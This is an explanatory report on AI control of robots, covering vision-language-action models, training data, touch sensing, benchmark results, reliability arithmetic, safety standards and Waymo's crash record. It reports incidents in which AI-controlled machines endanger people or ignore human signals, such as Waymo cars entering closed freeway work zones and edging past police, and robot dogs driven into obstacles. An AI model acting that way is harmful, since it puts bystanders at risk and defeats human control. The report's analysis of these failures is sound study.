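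π0.7 is somewhere in between. A separate image generator draws what the cameras should show a few seconds later, and the VLA takes these pictures as an extra input. Ai and colleagues found that they helped π0.7 fold laundry on a type of robot for which it had no folding demonstrations.

Generating video for every chunk is slow, so some developers train a model to predict frames but drop the prediction when the robot acts. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated tabletop tasks. Under familiar conditions, models that kept predicting frames succeeded 97.8% of the time, and those that stopped succeeded 96.9% of the time. When the experimenters changed things like the lighting, camera angle or layout, the rates fell to 68% and 54%. A single pass through the video network gave nearly all of the benefit, even though the future frames were still pure noise. The benefit therefore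 seems to come from the network's internal processing as it starts to predict the scene, rather than from the finished frames.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg, who teaches at Berkeley and co-founded the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, has estimated how far robot data lags behind web data. A person would need roughly 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video of their movements paired with the motor commands that produced them. In August 2025, the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many teleoperators working in parallel had made in under a year. At that rate, collecting as much training data for a robot model as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

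Goldberg didn't mean this as a forecast. Teleoperation is slow because each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a skilled person's. Xiaomi collected most of its data without robots, by having people carry handheld grippers with cameras into homes, shops, offices and factories and do the tasks there. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports more than 100,000 hours of these recordings, or about 11 years. The developers then used roughly 10,000 further hours, most of them from real robots, to teach the model to control robot arms and follow ordinary instructions. The 100,000 hours of recordings are far more than one year of data, but 100,000 years would be nearly 9,000 times as much.

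The extra data appears to help. When Xiaomi's researchers trained models on up to 20,000 hours of the recordings, adding data reduced the error in predicted movements more than enlarging the model did. They later fine-tuned the full model on four difficult tasks, using an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations per task. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5.

Hours are a crude measure, though, because variety seems to matter at least as much as quantity. Ambi's sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years, twice as much as Xiaomi collected, but all of it shows machines sorting packages. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 became much worse at simple new tasks, while removing a random fifth did far less harm.

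Robots probably don't need 100,000 years of data. A VLA starts from a model already trained on web data, so it doesn't need robot data to learn what a towel is. A 20-year-old has been awake for only about 117,000 hours, not much longer than Xiaomi's recordings. But people have a head start from evolution, as Moravec argued, and they also feel the objects they handle, which a camera doesn't record.

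### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Brooks thinks this missing information is decisive. He is arguing mainly against Figure and Tesla, which in 2025 planned to train humanoid robots largely on video of people at work. Figure reasoned that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so skills in everyday video should carry over to it. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, but he also has a commercial interest, because he founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots to customers who might otherwise wait for humanoids.

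Brooks argues that video, however much of it is collected, leaves out essential data because people rely so heavily on touch. People who expect video to be enough often point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where learning from huge datasets beat hand-written rules. Brooks replies that engineers first had to put the raw signal into a suitable form. Speech systems cut the sound into short frames and frequency bands, image networks preserve which pixels are next to each other, and language models divide text into common word fragments. Much of this preparation drew on older technology for recording speech, pictures and writing and sending them to people elsewhere. Nobody has developed a comparable technology for touch, so there is no standard way to record what a fingertip feels and play it back to someone else.

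Towels suit the current methods unusually well, according to Holson, so robots that fold laundry don't refute this argument. Pinching and lifting cloth takes little force, a camera can show whether the grip is good, and an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. Better tests would be lighting a match, or reaching behind a freezer to plug it in without seeing the socket.

Later experiments support Brooks on the value of touch. *Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) explains that a model without touch struggles when something blocks the view, or when the outcome depends on friction or softness that an image doesn't show. In *TAP-VLA* (2026), researchers measured the forces on a gripper's fingertips and drew them as arrows on the camera images. Across four tasks involving a lot of contact, the robot succeeded 78% of the time with the arrows and less than half the time with plain images. In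 *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, controlled a robot directly and succeeded in 14% of attempts with vision alone, 16% with touch alone and 30% with both.

A lack of touch also affects the demonstrations that models learn from. Pei describes a study of several teleoperation systems in which the operators of a camera-based one never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type, so that system produced no successful demonstrations of those tasks for a model to imitate.

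Robots may not need a huge archive of recorded touch. *SimpleTouch* (2026) reports an average success rate of 77.5% on six tasks after only 50 demonstrations of each, and its model beat one that had been trained with touch on a large scale. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), a model that forecasts touch signals averaged 95% on four tasks. These small tests cover particular skills, such as pushing a tube into a hole, and provide little evidence about dexterity in general. The SimpleTouch model also relies on a pretrained component to interpret the sensor readings, much like the prepared first stage that Brooks says touch needs.

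A robot can also detect some forces without touch sensors. When a finger meets resistance, its motor works harder and the joint falls behind its target. One hand in Pei's survey estimates forces from such signals to within 0.2 newtons. This may partly explain why π0.7, which takes in images and joint positions but no touch readings, can peel vegetables and operate an espresso machine.

Results from human video are better than Brooks's argument suggests. *HumanScale* (2026) pretrained models on 100 to 5,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, then trained them on robot data. The final error in predicted movements fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) found that success on four real tasks with robot hands rose with every increase in human video, up to 7,831 hours. In the largest test so far, the developers of a model called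 Dyna-2 raised the amount of human video from 1,000 hours to a million while keeping the later robot training the same, and the average score on 14 physical tasks rose from 20% to 53%, according to *ZEGO* (2026).

So video teaches robots something useful about handling objects, even though it doesn't record touch. But under a logarithmic law, each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor. Dyna-2's score rose 33 points with a thousandfold increase in data, or about 11 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, with no other improvements, a perfect score would take more than ten billion hours of video, which is over a million years. All of these models also trained on robot data afterwards, so none of the results shows that video alone is enough.

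Better recordings may matter more than additional ones. Pei reports that 10,000 hours of data from sensor gloves helped one model more than two million hours of web video did, when the same robot training followed. But *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that robots and people move differently, so even a perfect record of a human hand doesn't translate exactly into commands for a robot hand.

Simulation has done less to answer Brooks, because simulators are worst at modeling the contact forces that video leaves out. Robots have learned in simulation to turn a cube around in the hand, but a cube is rigid and always the same size. Developers still use simulated movements to supplement real ones. The training data for NVIDIA's GR00T N1 model, for example, included 780,000 simulated movements.

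Robots that are already at work can record data from real contact with objects and learn from their own mistakes. Kadam and Parsa describe a method that combines demonstrations, a robot's own attempts and corrections by experts, and trains the model to favour actions that turned out better than expected. Researchers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Goldberg expects fleets of working robots to supply much of the missing data, starting with narrow jobs like sorting packages and spreading to similar ones. However, robots need to be able to do many kinds of work before they can collect varied data this way.

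A fleet also records only what its sensors measure. Some touch sensors register pressure electrically, while others use a tiny camera to film how a soft pad deforms, so the readings from one robot hand are hard to use on another. Pei found little evidence so far that skills involving a lot of contact carry over between very different hands. Video from almost any camera can go into the same training set, but makers of a new robot hand still have to collect much of their touch data from scratch.

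## How well can AI control a robot on an unfamiliar task?

Most of the success rates so far come from robots whose developers had recorded demonstrations of the task or something close to it. A business would often rather explain a job in a sentence than record demonstrations. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with and without demonstrations over 41 days, from mid-September to late October.

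The test used four robots: the SO-101, a cheap single arm; the Franka, a research-grade single arm; a pair of YAM arms working together; and the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. Five of the eight AI models were VLAs. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, were frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Nobody had trained these three for the robots in the test, and they were not tested on the humanoid.

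### Tasks without practice

In the first part of the study, full-time operators took robots to 124 sites, including offices, homes, canteens, libraries and factories. An operator made up a task from whatever objects were there, wrote an instruction and rated the difficulty from 1 to 10. Two models then attempted the task in turn, on the same robot with the objects in the same places. The operator didn't know which model was which. The VLAs had learned from general recordings of the robot they were controlling, but no model got a demonstration of the task.

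The operators ran 5,699 of these paired comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling cloth. No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. The robots succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, but 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10. On these hardest tasks, they completed an average of 3.5% of the intermediate steps, so most attempts went wrong near the start.

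These percentages depend on which tasks the operators chose. The paired comparisons are more robust, because both models faced the same task. In the 901 comparisons between a frontier model and a VLA, the frontier model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led their VLA opponents by 11 to 12 percentage points of progress, while Grok 4.7 trailed by 7.5.

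Surprisingly, a general-purpose model can compete with models built for robots. Perhaps it interprets unusual instructions better, which would partly make up for its clumsier movements. But both kinds of model failed at the great majority of tasks, so a business could not yet rely on either to do a new job from a description.

### After 100 demonstrations

The second part of the study used 20 fixed tasks, five for each robot. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, and the researchers fine-tuned the five VLAs on them. Each model then attempted each task 25 times. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over each robot's five tasks.

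| Robot | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 (cheap single arm) | 77.6% | 82.4% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| Franka (research-grade single arm) | 84.0% | 42.4% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 40.8% |
| YAM (two arms) | 93.6% | 20.0% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the two YAM arms, π0.5 swept tissues into a dustpan, took a bowl out of a microwave and put cutlery on a tray in every attempt. On the Franka, it put a mug on a coaster in all 25 attempts but closed a laptop in only 17. In the other eight, the lid stopped just before it was fully closed.

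The best model for one task could fail completely at another. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer with the Franka every time but never got a marker into a pen holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer far enough but succeeded with the marker 88% of the time. Overall rankings were also a poor guide. Among the five VLAs on the Franka, π0.5 ranked last without task-specific training and first with it. The study covered only five models and used different tasks in its two parts, so this reversal could have several causes. Still, a buyer would do well to test a model on their own task and be ready to stop the robot. For safety reasons, operators stopped LingBot-VLA v2 after one attempt at putting a cup in a drawer, and GR00T N1.7 after nine attempts at the microwave. The table counts the attempts that never took place as failures.

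The humanoid attempted its tasks in homes in Malaysia. It had to put a plate in a dish rack, carry a box to a table, fold a towel, load a washing machine and hang up some keys. No model ever finished any of these tasks. The best model completed 23.2% of the steps on average, and in most of the tasks the first step was just to walk forward. The humanoid's tasks had more steps than most of the other tasks and usually involved walking as well as handling things, so the study can't show how much of the failure the robot's body caused.

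Comparing the two parts of the study gives only a rough measure of the effect of practice, because the tasks in the first part were much more varied. Still, the gap is so large that practice probably explains much of it. For a business, the value of this practice depends on how often a task recurs in the same form. The robot arms had 20 to 90 seconds for each task, so 100 demonstrations probably come to less than three hours of movement, plus the time to put everything back. A canteen that clears thousands of identical trays a week could easily justify that time. But a caretaker's day may consist of dozens of small jobs that each come up a few times a year, and recording 100 demonstrations of one such job would take longer than decades of doing it by hand.

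Replacing a freezer is an extreme case, since a restaurant does it perhaps once in ten years. The supplier installs freezers every day and could record demonstrations, but only in other customers' kitchens. Nguyen and colleagues recorded their demonstrations with the same robot and at the same site as the later test, so their results don't show whether a robot that had practised in one kitchen could do the job in another.

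### How a language model can move a robot

Frontier models mostly output text, so a program has to connect them to the robot. In RoboColosseum, the program sends the model the instruction, the latest camera images and the position of every joint. The model replies with a new target position for each joint and a short explanation. The program checks that the targets are within safe limits, moves the arm there and sends back new images. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished, gives up or reaches the limit of 30 replies. A vision-language-action model (VLA) updates its movements far more often, so it is more likely to correct a grasp that starts to slip.

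*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, compared several ways to control a robot other than setting joint positions, mostly in simulation. At the lowest level, the model sets the force of each motor. The models were too slow to do this in real time for a robot with legs, which needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright. They took several seconds over each command, so the researchers paused the simulation while the model worked out its reply. Even then, no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up.

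Alternatively, the model can write a program that reads the sensors and calculates the forces. The model may take minutes to write it, but the finished program runs as fast as the robot needs. Programs written by several models kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. A model can also train a small neural network, through trial and error in simulation, to control the robot. To do this, it has to define a reward, choose the training settings and work out why the first attempts fail.

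The easiest option is to use a prebuilt skill. Most commercial robot dogs, for example, can run a walking controller that takes a forward speed and a turning rate and moves the legs to match, so the language model only has to decide where to go. With such a controller, the models could navigate simple settings but got lost when they had to remember a layout or plan a long route.

For a robot arm, the ready-made skill can be a VLA. On simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, models that chose every hand movement themselves succeeded 0% to 5.5% of the time. They did far better when a VLA proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But on tasks the VLA could already do, every model did worse than the VLA alone, because the models kept overriding good proposals. The arrangement was more useful on three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone. The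 strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a significant share of those.

Berman and colleagues published these results in July 2026, and the frontier models in RoboColosseum are newer. The interface should still matter after the scores are outdated. A model that can't keep a robot upright may still be able to send it to the right room, so testing the model alone is weak evidence of what it could do with a good controller.

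### The robot dog and the beach ball

Two experiments at Anthropic, ten months apart, show how much of robotics is computer work. In the first, in August 2025, two teams of four employees each got a robot dog and had to make it fetch a beach ball. None of them was a robotics expert. One team could use Claude and the other had only the internet. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the hardest part for the team without Claude was connecting a laptop to the dog. There were several ways to do it, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team discarded the easiest method early on, and the organizers eventually gave them a hint.

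The team with Claude finished more tasks and took about half as long on those that both teams finished. It also told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organizer caught the dog and switched it off. By the end of the day, the dog could find the ball on its own and push it around, but not bring it back.

At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and it also got stuck on the connection. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and no team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Both human teams had finished four of the tasks, including connecting to the camera and to the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The team without Claude had taken 361 minutes to do these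 four, and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average over three trials. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, since a roboticist would presumably have been faster than either team. The tasks also suit a coding agent. The manufacturer's software controlled the robot's walking, and connecting to a sensor means reading documentation, trying some code and looking at the error message, where a failed attempt does no harm.

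Opus 4.7 did much worse with the ball. Its program could move the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there. People using a handheld controller could do this after some practice. When the ball drifted, they worked out how their last push had caused it and made the next one gentler. The human teams had also failed to write a program that could return the ball, but a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models very likely could too, given more time and better supporting software.

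### Drones and laboratory instruments

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports a similar experiment with a drone that has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs divided the job into five parts: building a 3D model of the office from video, locating the drone in it, flying between rooms, spotting the person, and following them. Good algorithms exist for all five, so the AI mainly has to choose suitable ones, adapt them and make them work together. Andon's staff set the baseline by doing this with help from coding agents. Fifteen AI models then attempted each part in simulation.

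In its best runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the baseline on every part except the 3D model, where it scored only about half as high. On average, it matched the baseline on three of the five parts. A model first beat the baseline in a single run about six months before any model did so consistently. On a real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than Andon's program did. But its faulty map of the office also made it navigate poorly, and it flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

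Agents need to control movement even less in laboratories, because many instruments there already do the physical work on command, but each manufacturer has its own software. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common format for connecting agents to equipment, which Fortune (2026) described as the company's first step into physical AI. Anthropic explains that each device gets a driver, a small program that translates simple commands such as "read the temperature" or "set the temperature" into the device's own language. Users can also write down some of what they know about a device that a program wouldn't show, such as the weight of a robot arm.

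Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to let an agent run a robot arm, a liquid-handling machine and a plate reader, which measures samples. The equipment was spread over three computers with incompatible software. Their experiments, which test how a substance's effect changes with its dose, went about three times faster than before. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent developed a controller for a laser that sometimes drifts off its required frequency. The controller brings the laser back without human help 99.3% of the time.

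Anthropic chose these examples to promote its product, and they don't show how often such projects fail. But they fit the results with robot dogs and drones. In each case an engineer had already turned a physical action into a command, and agents are good at issuing commands. The agent at QuEra could also measure its result immediately and repeat the process as often as needed, much as in software.

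The standard works only with equipment that has a programmable interface, which rules out most restaurant kitchen equipment. It also doesn't help an agent understand what is happening inside a device. At the biotechnology company Genentech, some protein samples foamed and caused errors. Claude treated the errors as software bugs until the researchers explained that the problem was physical.

### Seeing, planning and moving

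A robot that fails at a new task may have misread the scene, made a bad plan or moved badly. Robot trials rarely show which, because all three can lead to the same failure, such as a dropped cup. Seeing and planning are easier to study without a robot.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors of visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers. The most common error was misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers), followed by miscounting (23%). A model classified the errors, though a second model largely agreed with it. Images appeared in 58% of the questions, so one would expect many visual errors anyway.

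Comparing the models with people gives better evidence that vision is a particular weakness. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues first drafted, people did best at vision and worst at mathematics and rule-following. On the final set, the models did worst at vision and best at mathematics and rule-following. Another collection of easy visual questions, *HumanSightBench* (2026), also found consistent weaknesses. Giving a model more time to reason hardly helps with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics and rule-following, but by only 3 in vision. If a robot's model misjudges which side of a pipe a cable runs, more reasoning about the same picture probably won't correct the mistake, but a picture from another angle might.

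Berman and colleagues saw similar mistakes when models controlled a real robot dog. One model detected a small bin, judged it to be safely to the left and walked the dog straight into it. The dog caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was looking for a table, detected the table's reflection in a glass door and ran the dog at the door until somebody stopped it.

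Planning is a separate problem. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025), an engineer with experience making rocket parts, asked AI models how to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine, a routine job for a machinist. Most models couldn't describe the part correctly from images. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the part's features in about one attempt in four, but its plans still didn't work. It proposed holding the part by one end and drilling a hole in that end, where the clamp would be in the way. It also overlooked that such a long, thin part would bend or vibrate under the cutting tool, which Karvonen thought a beginner should notice at once.

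Later models improved. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a mechanical engineer who signs as Andy tested models of the Claude Opus 4.6 generation on two lathe parts. Some plans for the simpler part were right, but none for the harder part worked completely. The models usually put the operations in a sensible order and chose suitable stock. They sometimes left out a step they had included in other attempts, such as supporting the free end of the part, and one such omission can ruin everything that follows. Asking them to check their plans didn't help.

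By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could write its own code to plan the cuts for a part. In a simulation of 100 parts, this left 94.3% of the surface within a tenth of a millimetre of the design, according to *MillBill* (2026). The paper's own system, also called MillBill, reached 97.4%. It uses conventional software for the geometry and a much smaller language model only to choose the operations, tools and cutting speeds. The geometric software reached 97.0% without a language model, so most of the improvement came from using conventional software for the geometry. These figures don't give the share of usable parts, since an error on a small area of the surface can be enough to scrap a part. The simulation calculates only which material the cutter removes, so it would also miss the bending and vibration that Karvonen worried about.

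Moving is the hardest of the three to isolate, because when a gripper closes on air, it may have missed the place the model sent it to, or the model may have misjudged the distance. Berman and colleagues came close to separating these causes by giving models a cursor that they could move over the gripper camera's image to find out what was at a point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A map of the distance to everything in view made little difference, so the model seems to have needed one exact measurement more than a fuller picture.

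Practice doesn't remove the problem either. One of RoboColosseum's tasks for the SO-101 was to put a blue cube in an open drawer and close it. The models had been given 100 demonstrations at the same site and didn't need to work out a plan, but the robot never picked up the cube in 12% to 48% of attempts, depending on the model.

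## How reliable must a machine be to work among people?

A robot that gets 95% of its movements right sounds nearly ready for work. But most jobs consist of many movements in a row, and one failure can spoil the rest. Suppose a robot clears a restaurant table in n steps, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. The robot gets through two steps with probability p × p, through three with p × p × p, and through the whole task with

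P(success) = pⁿ

If clearing a table takes 20 steps, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time on each step clears about 82% of tables. At 95% per step, it clears about 36%. To clear 99% of tables, a robot could fail only about one step in 2,000.

Real errors are seldom independent. Some come in clusters. For example, poor light may make a robot fail several times at one table and not at all at the next, so it clears more tables than the formula predicts. Other errors make the next step harder, as when the robot nudges a glass to the edge of the table and then has to pick it up there. If engineers measured p on tidy tables, the formula will then predict too many cleared tables.

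### Noticing and repairing errors

People make many small mistakes too, but they usually notice them and try again. Suppose the robot notices a share d of its failed steps and gets one more try at each, with the same chance of success as before. Each step then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × d × p

A robot that succeeds on 95% of its tries at each step clears 59% of tables if it notices half its failures, and 95% if it notices all of them. A more skilful robot that gets 99% of steps right but never notices a failure clears only 82%.

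This calculation is weakest in assuming that the second try is as easy as the first. A cup that has tipped over, for example, is harder to grasp than one standing upright. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, studied this in simulation. They took attempts at tabletop tasks that had gone wrong, replayed the robot's movements up to the error, and had an AI model try to finish the task. Some errors were the models' own. Others came from random disturbances that the researchers added to the movements, or from people who deliberately steered the robot into errors.

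On one of the two simulators, the model UnifoLM completed 98.8% of tasks from a normal start but only 48% after an error. π0.5 recovered most often, 64.4% of the time, but did slightly worse than UnifoLM from a normal start. On the other simulator, the best recovery rate was 59.5%. If the robot in the restaurant noticed every error but could repair only 64% of them, it would clear about 70% of tables instead of 95%.

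That is only a rough illustration, because the researchers kept only errors of medium difficulty, from which a group of four models recovered between 10% and 90% of the time. Ordinary errors may be easier or harder on average. The models were also bad at recovering from their own errors. On the second simulator, they recovered from 15% to 20% of them, while the best other model recovered from 58% to 70% of the same ones. Part of this gap exists because the researchers had selected errors that the model that made them failed to overcome. Still, the gap suggests that letting the same model try again may not help much.

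A second AI model that watched the camera images for errors did help. When it raised an alarm, the researchers returned the simulation to an earlier moment and let π0.5 continue, which increased its recovery rate to 77%. A real robot can move its arm back, but it can't undo an error such as spilling wine. A similar monitor on the other simulator gave false alarms on about 13% of the images that came before any lasting error, which would cause many needless stops in a working robot. In a smaller test of 50 tasks, a person took the controls after the alarm and finished 88% of them.

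### Interventions per shift

When a robot can't correct an error, a person has to step in. The number of these interventions per shift is often more useful to a business than the success rate. The table assumes a robot that makes 1,000 picks in an eight-hour shift and needs help after every failure.

| Success rate per pick | Interventions per shift | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | about 10 minutes |
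| 99% | 10 | 48 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 | one shift |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | ten shifts |

The best average success rate in the RoboColosseum tests, 93.6% after 100 demonstrations of each task, would mean 64 interventions per shift. If each took two minutes, they would take more than two hours in total, so one person could look after at most three robots. At 99.9%, each robot would need only two minutes of help per shift, and one person could in principle look after dozens, though sometimes two robots would stop at once. A robot that fixed half its own failures would need half as many interventions. However, this count leaves out failures that nobody notices, such as a wrong item shipped to a customer.

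Showing that a robot is this reliable takes a lot of testing. In RoboColosseum, π0.5 succeeded in all 25 attempts at several tasks, but a robot that fails one time in ten would also succeed 25 times in a row about 7% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 picks without a failure to be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000. Serious injuries have to be far rarer than dropped parcels, so showing that a machine is safe takes even more experience.

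### Force, speed and falling

The oldest way to protect people from a robot is to keep them apart. Most factory robots work behind barriers, and the arm stops if somebody opens the gate. Without a barrier, sensors can track how close people are and slow or stop the arm when they come near. The space needed depends mainly on how quickly the arm can stop. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to detect them and stop, they will cover 80 centimetres in that time. The arm may also move towards them before it stops, so the safe distance is larger than that.

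If a robot works so close to people that it may touch them, its force and speed must be low enough that a collision doesn't injure anyone. A moving arm's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, but the arm then makes fewer picks per hour. Limits on the arm alone aren't enough, because what it handles also matters. A slow, weak arm is still dangerous if it is holding a kitchen knife, and an arm strong enough to move a freezer can crush a hand even at low speed.

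These measures usually rely on being able to stop the machine. When a fixed robot arm loses power, brakes can lock its joints, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. If its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, it gains as much energy as if it were running at about 14 kilometres per hour, and it may land on the person the emergency stop was meant to protect. Crouching or sitting down first would be safer, but the robot needs power and a working controller to do that, and a fault in the controller may be the reason for the stop.

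The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for factory robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). According to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*, one part covers the robots and the other covers their applications and the enclosures they work in. Both parts replace versions from 2011 and are now also European standards.

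The equivalent for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, isn't finished. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early version that experts can still comment on. Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write it, says work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would mean publication around mid-2028. ISO says the standard covers robots, whether legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A second part, on using these robots in particular applications, is to follow.

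Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover a humanoid that serves customers in a dining room. It also leaves out special hygiene requirements, which would matter in a kitchen. Other standards exist for robots in homes and similar places. Until ISO 25785-1 is finished, a company that puts humanoids next to its workers has to judge for itself how much risk from falls is acceptable.

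### Waymo's crash record

A car on a freeway can't safely switch itself off either. Driverless cars are the most mature case of an AI-controlled machine working among people, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the best-documented record. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 0.67 per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower.

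For these figures, Waymo counts all its crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. It compares them with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. People don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. The reduction would still be roughly three quarters without this correction.

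The comparison doesn't adjust for some factors, such as time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but the company has a stake in the result.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion, using data from about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate and trivial reports and judged which of the remaining crashes a person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes,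 and the results varied between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate their crash rates.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. But Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles to be compared and where they had problems in 2026.

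### The freeway suspensions

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the company recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into work zones. One passenger told ABC7 that his car drove through the cones and sped up while highway patrol officers shouted at it to stop.

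Freeway rides gradually resumed from late July, but the changes hadn't solved the problem. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near San Francisco on November 5. The next day, the highway patrol was holding back traffic on another freeway so that someone could clear debris. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes how a Waymo car approached the stopped traffic and edged towards a gap near the patrol cars. An officer swerved into the gap to block the car, which eventually returned to the line.

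On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

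### What remote staff can do

A Waymo car has nobody in the driver's seat, but Waymo says that in some difficult or uncommon situations, the car contacts a remote worker for more information about its surroundings. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" rather than autonomous, because many people work behind the scenes. The crash figures therefore measure the cars and their remote staff together, and don't show how safe the software would be alone.

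Remote help lets a company run a service before the software can handle every situation. Its cost depends on how often the cars request it. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so if one ride in a hundred needed help, the staff would get about 30 requests an hour. But if the car has to request help, it must first detect a problem, and mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not trigger a request. People near the car can't easily reach the remote staff either. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident with the patrol cars, so the officers had to improvise.

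### Rare situations and people's signals

Besides construction closures, Waymo's cars have handled other unusual situations badly. In May, the company suspended its service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather, after some cars drove into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* adds that the cars had trouble with school buses and with traffic lights that had gone dark in a power cut.

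Such situations barely affect an average over 271 million miles, which is one reason a machine can be much safer than people overall and still fail at something most people find easy. The cars also run much the same software, so a situation it can't handle may affect the whole fleet, as when three cars entered the same closure in one day. A good fix can reach every car too, but it is hard to confirm that it works, because engineers can't wait for thousands of floods or closures to test it. Reimer also points out that the software changes constantly, so miles driven with an older version are weaker evidence about the current one. Human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, and it is hard to say how much worse the cars are without knowing how often people do it.

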